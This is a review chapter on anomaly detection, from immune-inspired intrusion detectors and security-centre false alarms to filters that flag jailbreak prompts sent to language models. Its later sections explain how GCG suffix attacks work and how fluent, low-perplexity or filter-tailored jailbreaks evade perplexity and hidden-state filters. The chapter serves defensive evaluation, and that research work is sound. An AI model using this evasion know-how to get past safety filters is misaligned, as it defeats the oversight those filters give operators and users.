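In these experiments the scan and the file transfer never ran at the same time, but in a 2007 study they did. Greensmith and Aickelin (2010), in *Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection*, used a stealthier scan that never completes a connection and leaves no trace in the normal system logs. The scan covered 254 addresses, about 70 of them in use, and lasted more than an hour and a half.

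They chose seven signals with this scan in mind. For example, they had observed that packets average about 40 bytes during such a scan, compared with 70 to 90 bytes normally. They therefore set one safe signal to 0 for averages of 40 to 45 bytes and raised it in steps to 100 for averages above about 60, a rule that could almost detect the scan by itself.

When the machine was otherwise idle, the scanner scored above 0.5 early in the scan. Its score then dropped because the scan had slowed and the machine's behaviour had become steady. An attacker could exploit this, since a slow, regular scan produces a strong safe signal.

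In the other recording, someone was using the Firefox browser for downloads, chat and e-mail during the scan. Firefox and the scanner both averaged 0.16 over the session, with the same standard deviation, and Firefox at times reached the maximum of 1. Greensmith and Aickelin concluded that the scores alone could not separate the two programs. They suggested also counting each program's items, since the scanner produced nearly 90 percent of them at its busiest and Firefox less than 10 percent. But this would help only when the attacker's program is the busiest on the machine, and a large backup could easily produce more system calls than an intruder.

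Real users often run harmless programs during attacks, so this is a more serious failure than the abstract's phrase "some false positives" suggests. The experiments were also small, each with one monitored machine, one kind of scan and about half a dozen programs to tell apart. Scans took up a large share of the recorded time, so the results give almost no indication of how many false alarms there would be per day on a network where attacks are rare.

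### A weighted sum

Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009), in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, showed that the algorithm's signal processing amounts to a collection of linear classifiers. This is easy to see from the sums above. A cell returns the verdict "mature" if 2*P* + *D* − 3*S* is greater than *S*, in other words if

2*P* + *D* > 4*S*,

where the letters now stand for totals over the cell's lifetime. If each combination of *P*, *D* and *S* is a point in space, a flat plane separates the suspicious points from the safe ones. The lifespan rule is also linear. Changing the threshold moves its boundary but does not tilt it, so the boundaries of different cells are parallel, and even a large population cannot combine them into a more complicated shape. Stibor and colleagues concluded that the algorithm was of very limited use on complex problems.

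For instance, no weighted sum can represent the rule that both very low and very high traffic are suspicious while moderate traffic is not. Someone would first have to convert the traffic level into a signal that is high at both extremes, much as Greensmith and Aickelin did by hand with packet sizes.

A linear detector can still work. The probe that helps protect Claude is also little more than a weighted sum, but it uses far more numbers, and its weights come from training. The dendritic cell algorithm has only three or four categories of signal and its weights are fixed, so it cannot correct a bad choice by its designer.

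Its developers took the criticism seriously. Greensmith and Aickelin were among the authors of a 2011 experiment that Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues (2013), in *Quiet in Class*, describe. They wanted to know whether the algorithm had other strengths that would justify repairing it. The most promising was that each cell averages its signals over time, which smooths out noise. They generated 100 artificial data sets in which normal and anomalous periods alternated in long blocks, and compared four methods. From worst to best, these were:

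1. a trained linear classifier that judged each moment separately;
2. the dendritic cell algorithm;
3. the trained classifier, averaged over windows that varied in length as a dendritic cell's do;
4. the trained classifier, averaged over windows of a fixed length.

Averaging over time helped, but a plain average worked better than the immune-inspired version. Long blocks suit any method that averages, and the methods might have ranked differently on a brief attack. The experiment also left out the sampling of items, which the algorithm uses to attribute an anomaly to a program. Even so, Gu and colleagues thought the problems went beyond linear boundaries, and warned that "fixing" the algorithm one component at a time might leave nothing of it.

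### What its defenders could say

The algorithm did avoid the scaling problem of negative selection, because it generates no detectors and needs only a few additions and multiplications per cell each second. In *The Dendritic Cell Algorithm for Intrusion Detection* (2013), Gu, Greensmith and Aickelin also counted the lack of a training phase as an advantage, since nobody has to collect attack-free traffic. The algorithm's developers removed much of its randomness to make its behaviour easier to analyse. *The Deterministic Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (2010) reports that this version showed trends similar to the original's on the earlier port-scan data.

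In *The DCA*, Greensmith, Feyereisl and Aickelin (2010) compared the algorithm with a self-organising map, a standard technique for grouping similar data. The two detected scans about equally well and raised false alarms about the same processes, which suggests that those errors came more from the signals than from the method that processed them.

The algorithm avoided training by having an expert do the work instead. Gu and colleagues admitted that someone has to choose and categorise the signals again for every new problem, and that the necessary knowledge is not always available. They listed three standard statistical techniques that could automate the choice. Two need examples already labelled as normal or anomalous, which is the kind of training data the algorithm was supposed to do without. The third, principal component analysis, needs no labels, but it finds the combinations of measurements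 that vary most, and these may have nothing to do with attacks.

### Where the false alarms went

With danger theory, avoiding false alarms came to depend largely on choosing the right signals. A well-chosen safe signal could keep the algorithm from mistaking a file transfer for an attack, an improvement over flagging everything new. But the same algorithm flagged everything when the safe signal was wrong. Aickelin and Greensmith also report in *Sensing Danger* that changing the weights had no significant effect on detection, but badly chosen weights could raise the false-positive rate. No choice of whole-machine signals could clear Firefox, because it was running under the same conditions as the scanner.

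The same project's other detector, TLR, left this choice to software. It learned which system calls occurred during normal sessions on a file-transfer server and how much memory and other resources the server used. It then treated any level of resource use not seen in training as a danger signal, so "danger" again meant novelty. TLR detected 75 percent of attacks with a false-positive rate of 15 percent, which Aickelin and Greensmith considered comparable to other leading methods. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, those rates would produce about 200 false alarms for every attack detected.

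The signals in the port-scan experiments measured side effects that the experimenters already associated with scanning. They could not measure damage, because a port scan does none. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies one file might cause no network errors or unusual traffic, and the victim may not discover the harm until weeks later. Clear evidence of damage often comes too late to prevent it, and earlier signs such as heavy traffic usually have innocent explanations.

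## Anomaly detection on networks since 2010

Axelsson, and later Sommer and Paxson, had argued that anomaly detectors would overwhelm their users with false alarms. Researchers have since interviewed some of those users and counted their alarms. The alarms far outnumber the successful attacks, but most of the alarms in the field studies came from hand-written rules rather than anomaly detectors.

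### Analysts and their alarms

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches for intrusions and checks alarms. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres, most of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99 percent in the title comes from a remark by one lead analyst, not from a measurement. Other estimates varied widely. One respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts, and another found 50 in every 200.

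Most of these alarms were "benign triggers", which the interviewees distinguished from false alarms. In a benign trigger, the rule correctly matches what it describes, but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, one rule flags outdated versions of Java, which many companies knowingly run. Another looks for "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. One customer sells drop tables, apparently a kind of folding furniture, and every sale sets off the alarm.

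The distinction may explain why analysts in earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a major problem. According to *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), however, that finding differs from most studies, and the volume of false alarms is one cause of analyst burnout.

Analysts still wanted the tools. Only six of the 20 respondents agreed that current intrusion detection systems are inadequate at detecting attacks, while seven disagreed and seven were neutral. Interviewees valued the systems as a first indication of an attack and for coping with large volumes of traffic, but did not trust them to act alone. Of the 20 respondents, 18 wanted a person to check the alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues describe how this caution can do harm. A new detector at the retailer Target found malware and raised an alarm before thieves took customers' card data in 2013,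 but the security team ignored it. The team had earlier switched off the function that would have deleted the malware automatically.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that one monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022 at an American supercomputing centre. The centre's nine-person security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Even after a router began handling many of them automatically, about 13,000 a day remained, or some 1,400 per person.

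Only 0.01 percent of the alerts related to successful attacks. At least 27 percent came from failed attempts, and 49 percent were benign triggers, including 2.7 million alerts from security tests the centre had arranged itself. Yang and colleagues could not classify the rest. The tool's precision is therefore about one in 10,000 if only successful attacks count, and more than one in four if failed attempts count too.

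The tool also missed four of the 11 successful attacks in those four years, raising no relevant alert. In all four, the intruder was using a stolen account. Users, administrators or other tools discovered these attacks.

These rules had precision as poor as Axelsson had feared from anomaly detectors, yet security teams kept using rules and largely avoided anomaly detection. Only two of the 20 people in the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues used tools based on machine learning. One lead analyst expected such a tool to raise many false alarms, because it would learn what is normal and people don't do the same thing every day. But false alarms can't be the whole explanation, since the rules raised many too. The analysts most respected alarms from rules they had designed for their own network. They knew exactly what such a rule had matched and could change it, whereas an anomaly score doesn't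 show exactly what triggered it or give them a rule to change.

Even experienced operators can find it hard to explain why an alarm is false. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from their own network. The employees classified 83 percent of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification.

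### Faults in newer test data

The DARPA and KDD collections had serious faults, and researchers gradually replaced them. One of the most widely used successors is CICIDS2017, five days of simulated traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, with about 2.8 million flows. (A flow is a summary of one connection: how long it lasted, how many packets it contained and so on.)

Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, examined it by hand and found errors at almost every stage:

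- The software that produced the flows treated a connection as finished when one side said goodbye, although both sides have to. The leftover packets became flows of their own, and these meaningless fragments made up 25.9 percent of the data.
- The labels depended only on addresses and times. Any connection between an attacker and a victim during an attack counted as an attack, even if it failed or carried no data.
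- One of the denial-of-service tools closed each connection when it should have held it open, so the attack did not work.

Engelen and colleagues rebuilt the flows, relabelled the failed attempts as harmless, and trained the same kind of classifier on both versions. They scored each one by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is high only if both are high.

| Type of attack | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
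|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Average, weighted by class size | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average did not change, because harmless traffic and a few very common attacks dominate it, so it hid the problem. The last two attacks have so few flows that their scores mean little. For botnet traffic, the classifier trained on the original data had learned to rely partly on packets that abort a connection. It was therefore detecting failed connections in part, much as Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector had detected the laboratory's machines.

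*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes duplicated packets and attacks without labels. OpTC, a newer dataset from DARPA, also has errors and imprecise labels, according to Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025).

Correcting the data raised the scores, but stricter tests lowered them. Researchers usually shuffle all the flows, train on a portion such as 70 percent, and test on the rest. But one attack can generate thousands of nearly identical flows, so the test contains close copies of the training examples. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, instead held out whole attack campaigns for testing. On the original CICIDS2017, the best F1 score for telling attacks from harmless traffic fell from 0.997 to 0.596. On a corrected version it was 0.949.

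Together, these results suggest that faults in the data caused most of the classifiers' failures and that shuffling had hidden them. A classifier can memorise the accidental features of each campaign, which helps as long as the test includes part of the same campaign. Campos, and Engelen and colleagues, tested classifiers trained on labelled attacks rather than anomaly detectors, but researchers evaluate anomaly detectors on the same data.

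Immune-inspired research continued to use even older traffic. The review *Discovering anomalies in big data* describes a "cyber immune system" by Bejoy and colleagues, which combines negative selection with positive selection (keeping detectors that match self). They tested it on NSL-KDD, whose connection records come from DARPA's 1998 simulation, so even an excellent score would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a modern network. In *What Does Normal Even Mean?*, Wilkinson and Thomson (2025) examined common data sets, still including NSL-KDD, and found that most of the papers they reviewed took the labels at face value.

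### Detectors on unfamiliar networks

A more direct test is to train a detector on one network and try it on another. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, using two public datasets, one of them from internet-connected devices. When trained and tested on the same dataset, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was 95.1 percent accurate on the first and 99.8 percent on the second. When it was trained on one and tested on the other, its accuracy was 38.1 percent in one direction and 39.5 percent in the other.

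Part of this drop comes from the set-up, because the detectors could use only the seven features that the two collections share. Logistic regression, a simpler method, appeared to transfer best, with an accuracy of 77.8 percent and a detection rate of 99.8 percent in one direction. But attacks made up about 78 percent of that test, and the published figures imply that the method also flagged nearly every harmless record as an attack.

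Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *IDSMorph*. Using 14 collections, they trained 16 earlier detectors, several of them anomaly-based, on one collection at a time and tested them on the others. F1 scores fell by an average of 55 points out of 100. Retraining with 5 percent of the data from the new network helped, but the scores still fell by more than 34 points.

*Self-Supervised Transformer-based Contrastive Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) points out that harmless traffic can differ vastly between networks, so an anomaly detector that compares new flows with one network's harmless traffic easily mistakes harmless traffic from another network for an attack.

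In the results from Campos, a random forest trained on CICIDS2017 scored 0.776 on its 2018 successor, which simulated similar attacks on a different network. The best classifier trained on 2018 data scored 0.767 on campaigns absent from its training data, so moving to another network did not lower the score beyond the effect of a new campaign. In the opposite direction, the best score was 0.459, against 0.596 for training on the 2017 network itself. How much a detector loses evidently depends on the pair of networks, so a single figure such as 55 points should not be read as a constant.

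### Where anomaly scores help

Anomaly detection was originally attractive because it could catch attacks nobody had seen before, and some evidence supports this. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic* (2025), a neural network trained on known attacks from CICIDS2017 caught only 17.5 percent of flows from new kinds of attack. A one-class support vector machine, the method Stibor had recommended, caught 65 percent but also flagged up to 7 percent of harmless flows. At the 7 percent rate, if one flow in 10,000 belonged to an attack, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

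Detectors do better when they monitor something narrow and stable. Fu and colleagues built their system, IDSMorph, on this idea. They recorded ten Google searches and found that packet contents differed a good deal between searches, with a correlation of about 0.6, while packet sizes barely differed, with a correlation of about 0.99. IDSMorph therefore learns a separate model of normal use for each service. It groups similar connections, takes the centre of the largest group as normal, and flags connections that lie too far from it. It moves the centre as traffic changes.

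IDSMorph's F1 score fell by at most 0.12 points between networks. Its test differed somewhat from the other detectors' because it relearns normal behaviour from unlabelled traffic on the new network, while they relied on what they had learned elsewhere. The result is good evidence that a detector should learn normal behaviour on the network where it will be used. The evidence for IDSMorph's near-perfect scores is weaker, because they come from its designers' own tests. The method also assumes that attackers control fewer than half the devices. If most of the traffic to a service is hostile, IDSMorph will learn that traffic as normal.

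Google uses an anomaly detector called Facade to look for employees who misuse their access. It learns from ordinary activity logs and compares what someone opens with that person's history and with what colleagues open. *Facade* (2024) reports an extremely low false-positive rate and precision high enough for a very large organisation. This is the developers' own account, but the system is in daily use, and few other detectors in this literature ever were.

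A narrow domain doesn't guarantee success, though. The messages between a car's electronic components are far more regular than office network traffic, yet *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026) reports that a detector with an F1 score of 99.9 percent on one collection of these messages did substantially worse on two others.

Anomaly scores can also help people decide where to look first. Klein, van der Mei and colleagues applied them to traffic from Locked Shields 2017, a cyber-defence exercise, and found 50 previously unknown intrusions among 500 anomalies. One new intrusion for every ten cases is a good rate for an analyst, although an exercise contains many more attacks than an ordinary week.

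Yang and colleagues tried something similar with their rule-based alerts. For each computer and day, they added up how rare the different types of alert were. All three successful attacks that they could check stood out clearly, but three is a small sample, and they chose to present the measures that separated attacks best. Another measure, based on how irregular the daily number of alerts was, picked out only one of the three. No ranking of alerts can find the four attacks that set off no relevant alert.

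### What survives of the immune system

Some companies sell anomaly detectors as "immune systems" for networks, but the field studies provide little independent evidence about these products. Alahmadi and colleagues did not evaluate individual products. The closest evidence they cite is a 2019 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which users of machine-learning tools were dissatisfied with the false positives and the amount of skilled attention the tools needed.

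Slips, an open-source intrusion detection and prevention system, uses the biology more modestly. In its 2026 design notes, the system keeps negative selection but derives candidate detectors from confirmed attacks, for instance as variants of a pattern that appeared in one, instead of generating them at random. It then tests the candidates against a stored collection of harmless traffic and rejects any that raise too many false alarms, or restricts them to narrower circumstances. Kim and Bentley had recommended a similar role for negative selection. This approach avoids the enormous number of candidates that made the 1994 algorithm slow. It also improves on the thymus in one respect, because the software can repeat the check whenever a detector or the traffic changes.

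These detectors, however, mostly find attacks similar to ones that someone has already confirmed. To detect new attacks, Slips depends on a separate set of signals, such as unusual volumes or changes in behaviour. According to the notes, these signals are comparable to the danger signals of damaged tissue, but they are also the most likely to go wrong as normal behaviour drifts.

Slips therefore limits the response an anomaly can trigger. One strong signal is enough for a mild response, such as slowing a connection or blocking it briefly. A disruptive response requires two independent signals, typically one that identifies a known technique and one that shows abnormal behaviour. Signals drawn from the same data do not count as independent. Blocks expire, and Slips removes detectors from memory if they begin to raise false alarms.

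The notes describe a design but give no detection or false-alarm rates, so it remains unclear whether it works better than its predecessors. They do show how much the ambition has shrunk since 1994. They warn against calling a detector a "T cell" and assuming the work is finished, and they use immunology mainly to decide when a system should act, how strongly, and when it should stop.

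## Jailbreak filters that look for unusual prompts (2023–2026)

In 2023, search programs began to produce jailbreaks that looked nothing like ordinary prompts. The best-known program, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a suffix of about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) to a harmful request and changes the suffix step by step until the model starts to comply. The result usually reads like gibberish, so researchers tried anomaly detection, first by measuring how strange a prompt's wording was and later by examining how a model represents the prompt.

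### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *t* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/*t*) Σ ln *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)],

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent English has a low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the previous ones. A garbled suffix is not predictable at all.

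In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to score about 1,400 prompts made with GCG. Nearly 90 percent had a perplexity above 1,000. Most of the roughly 175,000 harmless prompts scored far lower, but some scored ten times higher than the attacks. These high-scoring harmless prompts were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English. Because GCG prompts are long, they trained a classifier on perplexity and length together. On the test set, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

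In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore responded only to the garbled suffix that a GCG attack adds to a request, and ignored harmful content. It caught nearly every GCG attack on five models. A second version checked the prompt ten tokens at a time, so that a long fluent passage could not hide a short garbled one. The two versions wrongly flagged an average of 6 and 9 percent of ordinary instructions, respectively. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to refuse one harmless request in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

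When researchers changed GCG to also aim for low perplexity, most attacks got past the simple filter, but only 20 to 30 percent got past the ten-token version. Evidently, the search program could not easily produce text that was both fluent and effective. People never had that difficulty, and newer programs, some of which use a language model to write the attack, have largely overcome it.

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured how well perplexity separates fluent attacks from harmless prompts. They used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so a useless filter scores 0.5. On one group of hand-written jailbreaks, perplexity scored between 0.49 and 0.53 across six models. On another kind of attack, it scored below 0.03 for two models, because the attacks were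 nearly always *more* predictable than the harmless prompts. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found the same weakness with 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. A perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 trials that reused these 100 prompts.

Google's experience with prompt injection was similar. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against attacks written in readable text. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

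Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, propose a more sensitive filter for fluent suffixes. It tracks the model's uncertainty about each next token and looks for a lasting rise, so one odd word does not trigger an alarm. This may help against suffixes that a program has optimised. But a harmful request inside a well-written story may not cause such a rise, because perplexity and similar measures reflect how predictable the wording is, and harmful requests can use ordinary wording.

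### What counts as normal inside a model

Later filters tried to detect unusual meaning instead, often using the hidden states of the model they protect. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) explain that early layers mostly represent local wording patterns, while deeper layers represent meaning and the task at hand. They found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts formed separate clusters in several models. However, they trained their detector on examples of both, whereas an anomaly-based filter has no jailbreak examples to learn from.

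An anomaly-based filter treats a prompt as normal if it falls within the region occupied by a collection of harmless prompts. The collection usually comes from public sets of instructions such as Alpaca, which a language model wrote, and Dolly, which people wrote. These sets do not record what the users of any particular service ask, so the harmless prompts the filter learns from may differ from those it receives in use.

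In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make a case for this approach that recalls 1994. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so they argue that a filter should learn what safe use looks like and flag everything else. Their filter uses three separate models, rather than the protected model's hidden states, to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. It then measures how closely harmless prompts from a collection of about 40,000 surround a new prompt, and applies a standard anomaly detector such as the one-class support vector machine that Stibor had recommended.

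On two collections of offensive language, the filter caught 95 percent of the harmful texts, with false-positive rates of 2.0 and 3.5 percent. The best competing safety models had false-positive rates of 75.2 and 61.7 percent when catching as many. But the harmful texts in both tests were Twitter posts, while the harmless ones were instructions from the same sources as the training data, so a filter could do well by telling tweets from instructions. Style probably doesn't fully explain the filter's performance, because Ganguly and colleagues also report 75 percent fewer wrongful refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

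Two of the filter's four measurements would probably also reveal less in ordinary traffic than in the test. Both depend on a prompt's nearest neighbours among the other prompts in the test. When the test is full of attacks, these neighbours are often other attacks, but in ordinary traffic nearly all of them would be harmless.

Chen and colleagues use a much simpler signal, the probability that a model gives to the first token of its answer. They expected jailbreaks to lower it by pushing the model toward both answering and refusing. This worked on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. But on two versions of Vicuna, another open model, one kind of attack raised the probability, giving AUROCs of 0.17 and 0.05. Adding "You are a good Assistant." before each prompt and rescaling the probabilities raised the two scores to 0.80 and 0.94. Jailbreaks can therefore lower the probability on one model and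 raise it on another, and an operator could discover which only by trying real jailbreaks.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

In June 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, presented a filter that follows a prompt through every layer of the model. It works as follows:

1. The operator collects 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. The malicious ones are plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.
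2. The model processes all 1,600, and the filter stores the last token's hidden state at each layer.
3. When a new prompt arrives, the filter sorts the reference prompts at each layer by their distance from it. It then takes the average rank of the ten nearest benign ones.
4. These averages, one for each layer, form a sequence. An anomaly detector trained only on the sequences of benign prompts gives it a score.

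Some possible averages show what the numbers mean:

| Position of the ten nearest benign prompts | Average rank |
|---|---|
| They are the ten nearest prompts of any kind | 5.5 |
| They alternate with malicious prompts, which come first | 11 |
| They come after 20 malicious prompts | 25.5 |

A harmless prompt should stay near 5.5 at every layer. A jailbreak contains a harmful request, but its wording is designed to make the model answer. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, jailbreaks resembled malicious prompts most around layers 16 to 20, then moved closer to benign prompts after about layer 22. Other jailbreaks moved back and forth several times. A filter that reads only one layer may therefore miss a jailbreak that looks harmless at that layer.

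The detector in the last step is an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees. To build each tree, the algorithm takes a random sample of the benign sequences, picks a layer at random, and splits the sample at a random value between the lowest and highest rank at that layer. It keeps splitting the resulting groups this way until each sequence is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual sequences end up alone sooner. For example, if all but one of the ranks at some layer lie between 5.5 and 12 and the last is 60, a random split at that layer has an 88 percent chance of falling in the gap and isolating the outlier. To score a new prompt, the filter passes its sequence down 500 such trees and averages the number of splits along the way. Fewer splits mean a higher anomaly score. The alarm threshold is the score that only 5 percent of benign prompts exceed.

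Although the forest learns only from benign sequences, the filter needs malicious reference prompts to work. If every reference prompt were benign, the ten nearest would always have ranks 1 to 10, and every value in every sequence would be 5.5. The filter therefore measures whether a prompt is closer to harmless requests than to harmful ones, not how unfamiliar it is. A strange but harmless prompt may be far from all 1,600 reference prompts and still have benign ones nearest. This is an important improvement on the network detectors, which had no way to distinguish unfamiliar from harmful.

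These filters also avoid the heavy computation that early negative selection required. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, comparing a prompt with the whole reference set takes about 210 million multiplications, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion to process a single token.

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter against ten kinds of jailbreak on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. Its AUROC averaged 0.94, with a low of 0.84, and it beat all seven competitors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and jailbreak. On Llama 2, it caught 95 percent of GCG attacks while wrongly flagging 5 percent of ordinary prompts. Attacks tailored to each filter sharply reduced detection by earlier hidden-state filters, but reduced this filter's detection less.

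Detection also depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. In another test with GCG attacks, the filter performed as follows:

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 5% | 93% |
| 2.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 19% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the tests used 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, and 0.1 percent of 500 is half a prompt. Still, all the filters in this comparison did badly at that setting, and a public service may need a rate that low because attacks make up far less than half of its prompts.

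### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Pseudo-malicious prompts look harmful but are harmless, such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" or a shopkeeper's question about common methods of shoplifting. Zhang and colleagues set eight filters, including their own, to a false-positive rate of about 5 percent on prompts from Dolly, then tested them on pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench.

Three of the seven competitors, HSF, HiddenDetect and SaP, read hidden states. GradSafe and GradCuff measure how the model responds to small numerical changes. SmoothLLM changes random characters in copies of the prompt and compares the model's answers, and SelfDefend uses a second language model to check the prompt.

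| Filter | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| GradCuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | 95% | 5% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most detectors show a sharp increase in false positives, but the results in their table are mixed. SelfDefend and HSF did very badly, and the false-positive rates of GradCuff and GradSafe roughly doubled. HiddenDetect's rate hardly changed, while SmoothLLM and SaP flagged slightly fewer pseudo-malicious prompts than ordinary ones. SmoothLLM nearly matched the new filter on this test, where the difference between 4 and 2 percent is ten prompts out of 500.

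The false-positive rate can change so much because the alarm threshold is a fixed score, chosen to suit one collection of harmless prompts. Suppose the scores of ordinary prompts follow a bell curve and 5 percent of them exceed the threshold. If pseudo-malicious prompts score one standard deviation higher on average, the same threshold flags 26 percent of them. If they score two standard deviations higher, it flags 64 percent. A filter that responds to words such as "bomb" or "steal" will show a shift like this, but other filters may not.

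How much this matters to a service depends on what its users ask. If one harmless prompt in ten were pseudo-malicious, SelfDefend's overall false-positive rate would rise from 4 to about 9 percent, and GradCuff's from 5 to 5.7 percent. A service for nurses, locksmiths or crime writers would receive many more such prompts. Network detectors had the same problem when administrators moved them to a network with different harmless traffic.

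The same study's main comparison also suggests this sensitivity. Its harmless prompts included messages that real users had typed into a public chat demonstration, and SmoothLLM had an AUROC of only 0.55 against GCG attacks on Llama 2. A filter that catches 95 percent of attacks while flagging 6 percent of harmless prompts must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.94, or 0.89, on the same data. The two tests must therefore have differed in some important way, most likely in their harmless prompts.

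The experiment's design also helped keep the new filter's false-positive rate down to 2 percent. Of the filter's 800 benign reference prompts, 200 were pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues also left out any pseudo-malicious prompts that the model itself refused to answer, which probably removed the hardest cases for every filter. To make the comparison fairer, they trained the other seven filters on pseudo-malicious prompts too. All seven then flagged fewer of these prompts, but six also caught fewer attacks. SaP's detection rate fell from 73 to 41 percent. SelfDefend still caught 99 percent of attacks, and its false-positive rate on pseudo-malicious prompts fell from 55 to 26 percent.

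The new filter evidently makes better use of such examples than its competitors do. The test does not show how it would treat kinds of pseudo-malicious prompts missing from its reference set. A version for models that accept images flagged 1.4 percent of pseudo-malicious inputs on one model and 7.3 percent on another, again after receiving examples from the same collection.

### Negative selection in a learned space

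Manifold Trajectory Kinetics stores examples and makes no detectors for nonself. *Immuno-VLM* (Fang, Fang and Ji, 2026) revives negative selection, but to recognise images rather than detect jailbreaks. It starts with CLIP, a model that places images and descriptions in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog". CLIP tends to assign every image to a known class, so it may label a robotic dog a golden retriever. Fang and colleagues want it to reject such images as unfamiliar.

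Here self is the set of known classes, and the detectors are written descriptions. For each class, a language model describes things someone could mistake for it, such as a husky for "wolf", or puts it in an impossible setting, such as a car underwater. A filter then acts as the thymus by discarding descriptions too close to the class, which may be synonyms for it. It also discards those too far away to be useful. Fang and colleagues train a small extra network to move images of known classes away from the remaining descriptions. A new image counts as unfamiliar if it is not clearly closer to a known class than to one of these descriptions.

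They also prove why random detectors would fail. In a space with *d* dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a similarity of at least *ε* to a given class, in either direction, is no more than

2*e*<sup>−*dε*²/2</sup>.

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter keeps descriptions with a similarity between 0.3 and 0.7. With 512 dimensions and *ε* = 0.3, the formula gives a probability of about one in five billion, so practically no random detector would be close enough to a class to help define its boundary. Random spheres failed on network data for the same reason.

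The experiments agree with the theory. On ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool image classifiers, the results were:

| Source of detectors | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (CLIP alone) | 0.668 |
| Random noise | 0.682 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.725 |
| Language model, unfiltered | 0.798 |
| Language model, filtered, with a separate threshold for each class | 0.834 |

Random noise added almost nothing. Even random words did better, presumably because they fall in the parts of the space where real things lie. Most of the improvement came from the language model's knowledge of which things are similar. The filter's contribution is harder to judge because the last row of the table also changes the thresholds. In another experiment, removing only the filter's lower limit reduced the AUROC to 0.721. That is worse than having no filter at all, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

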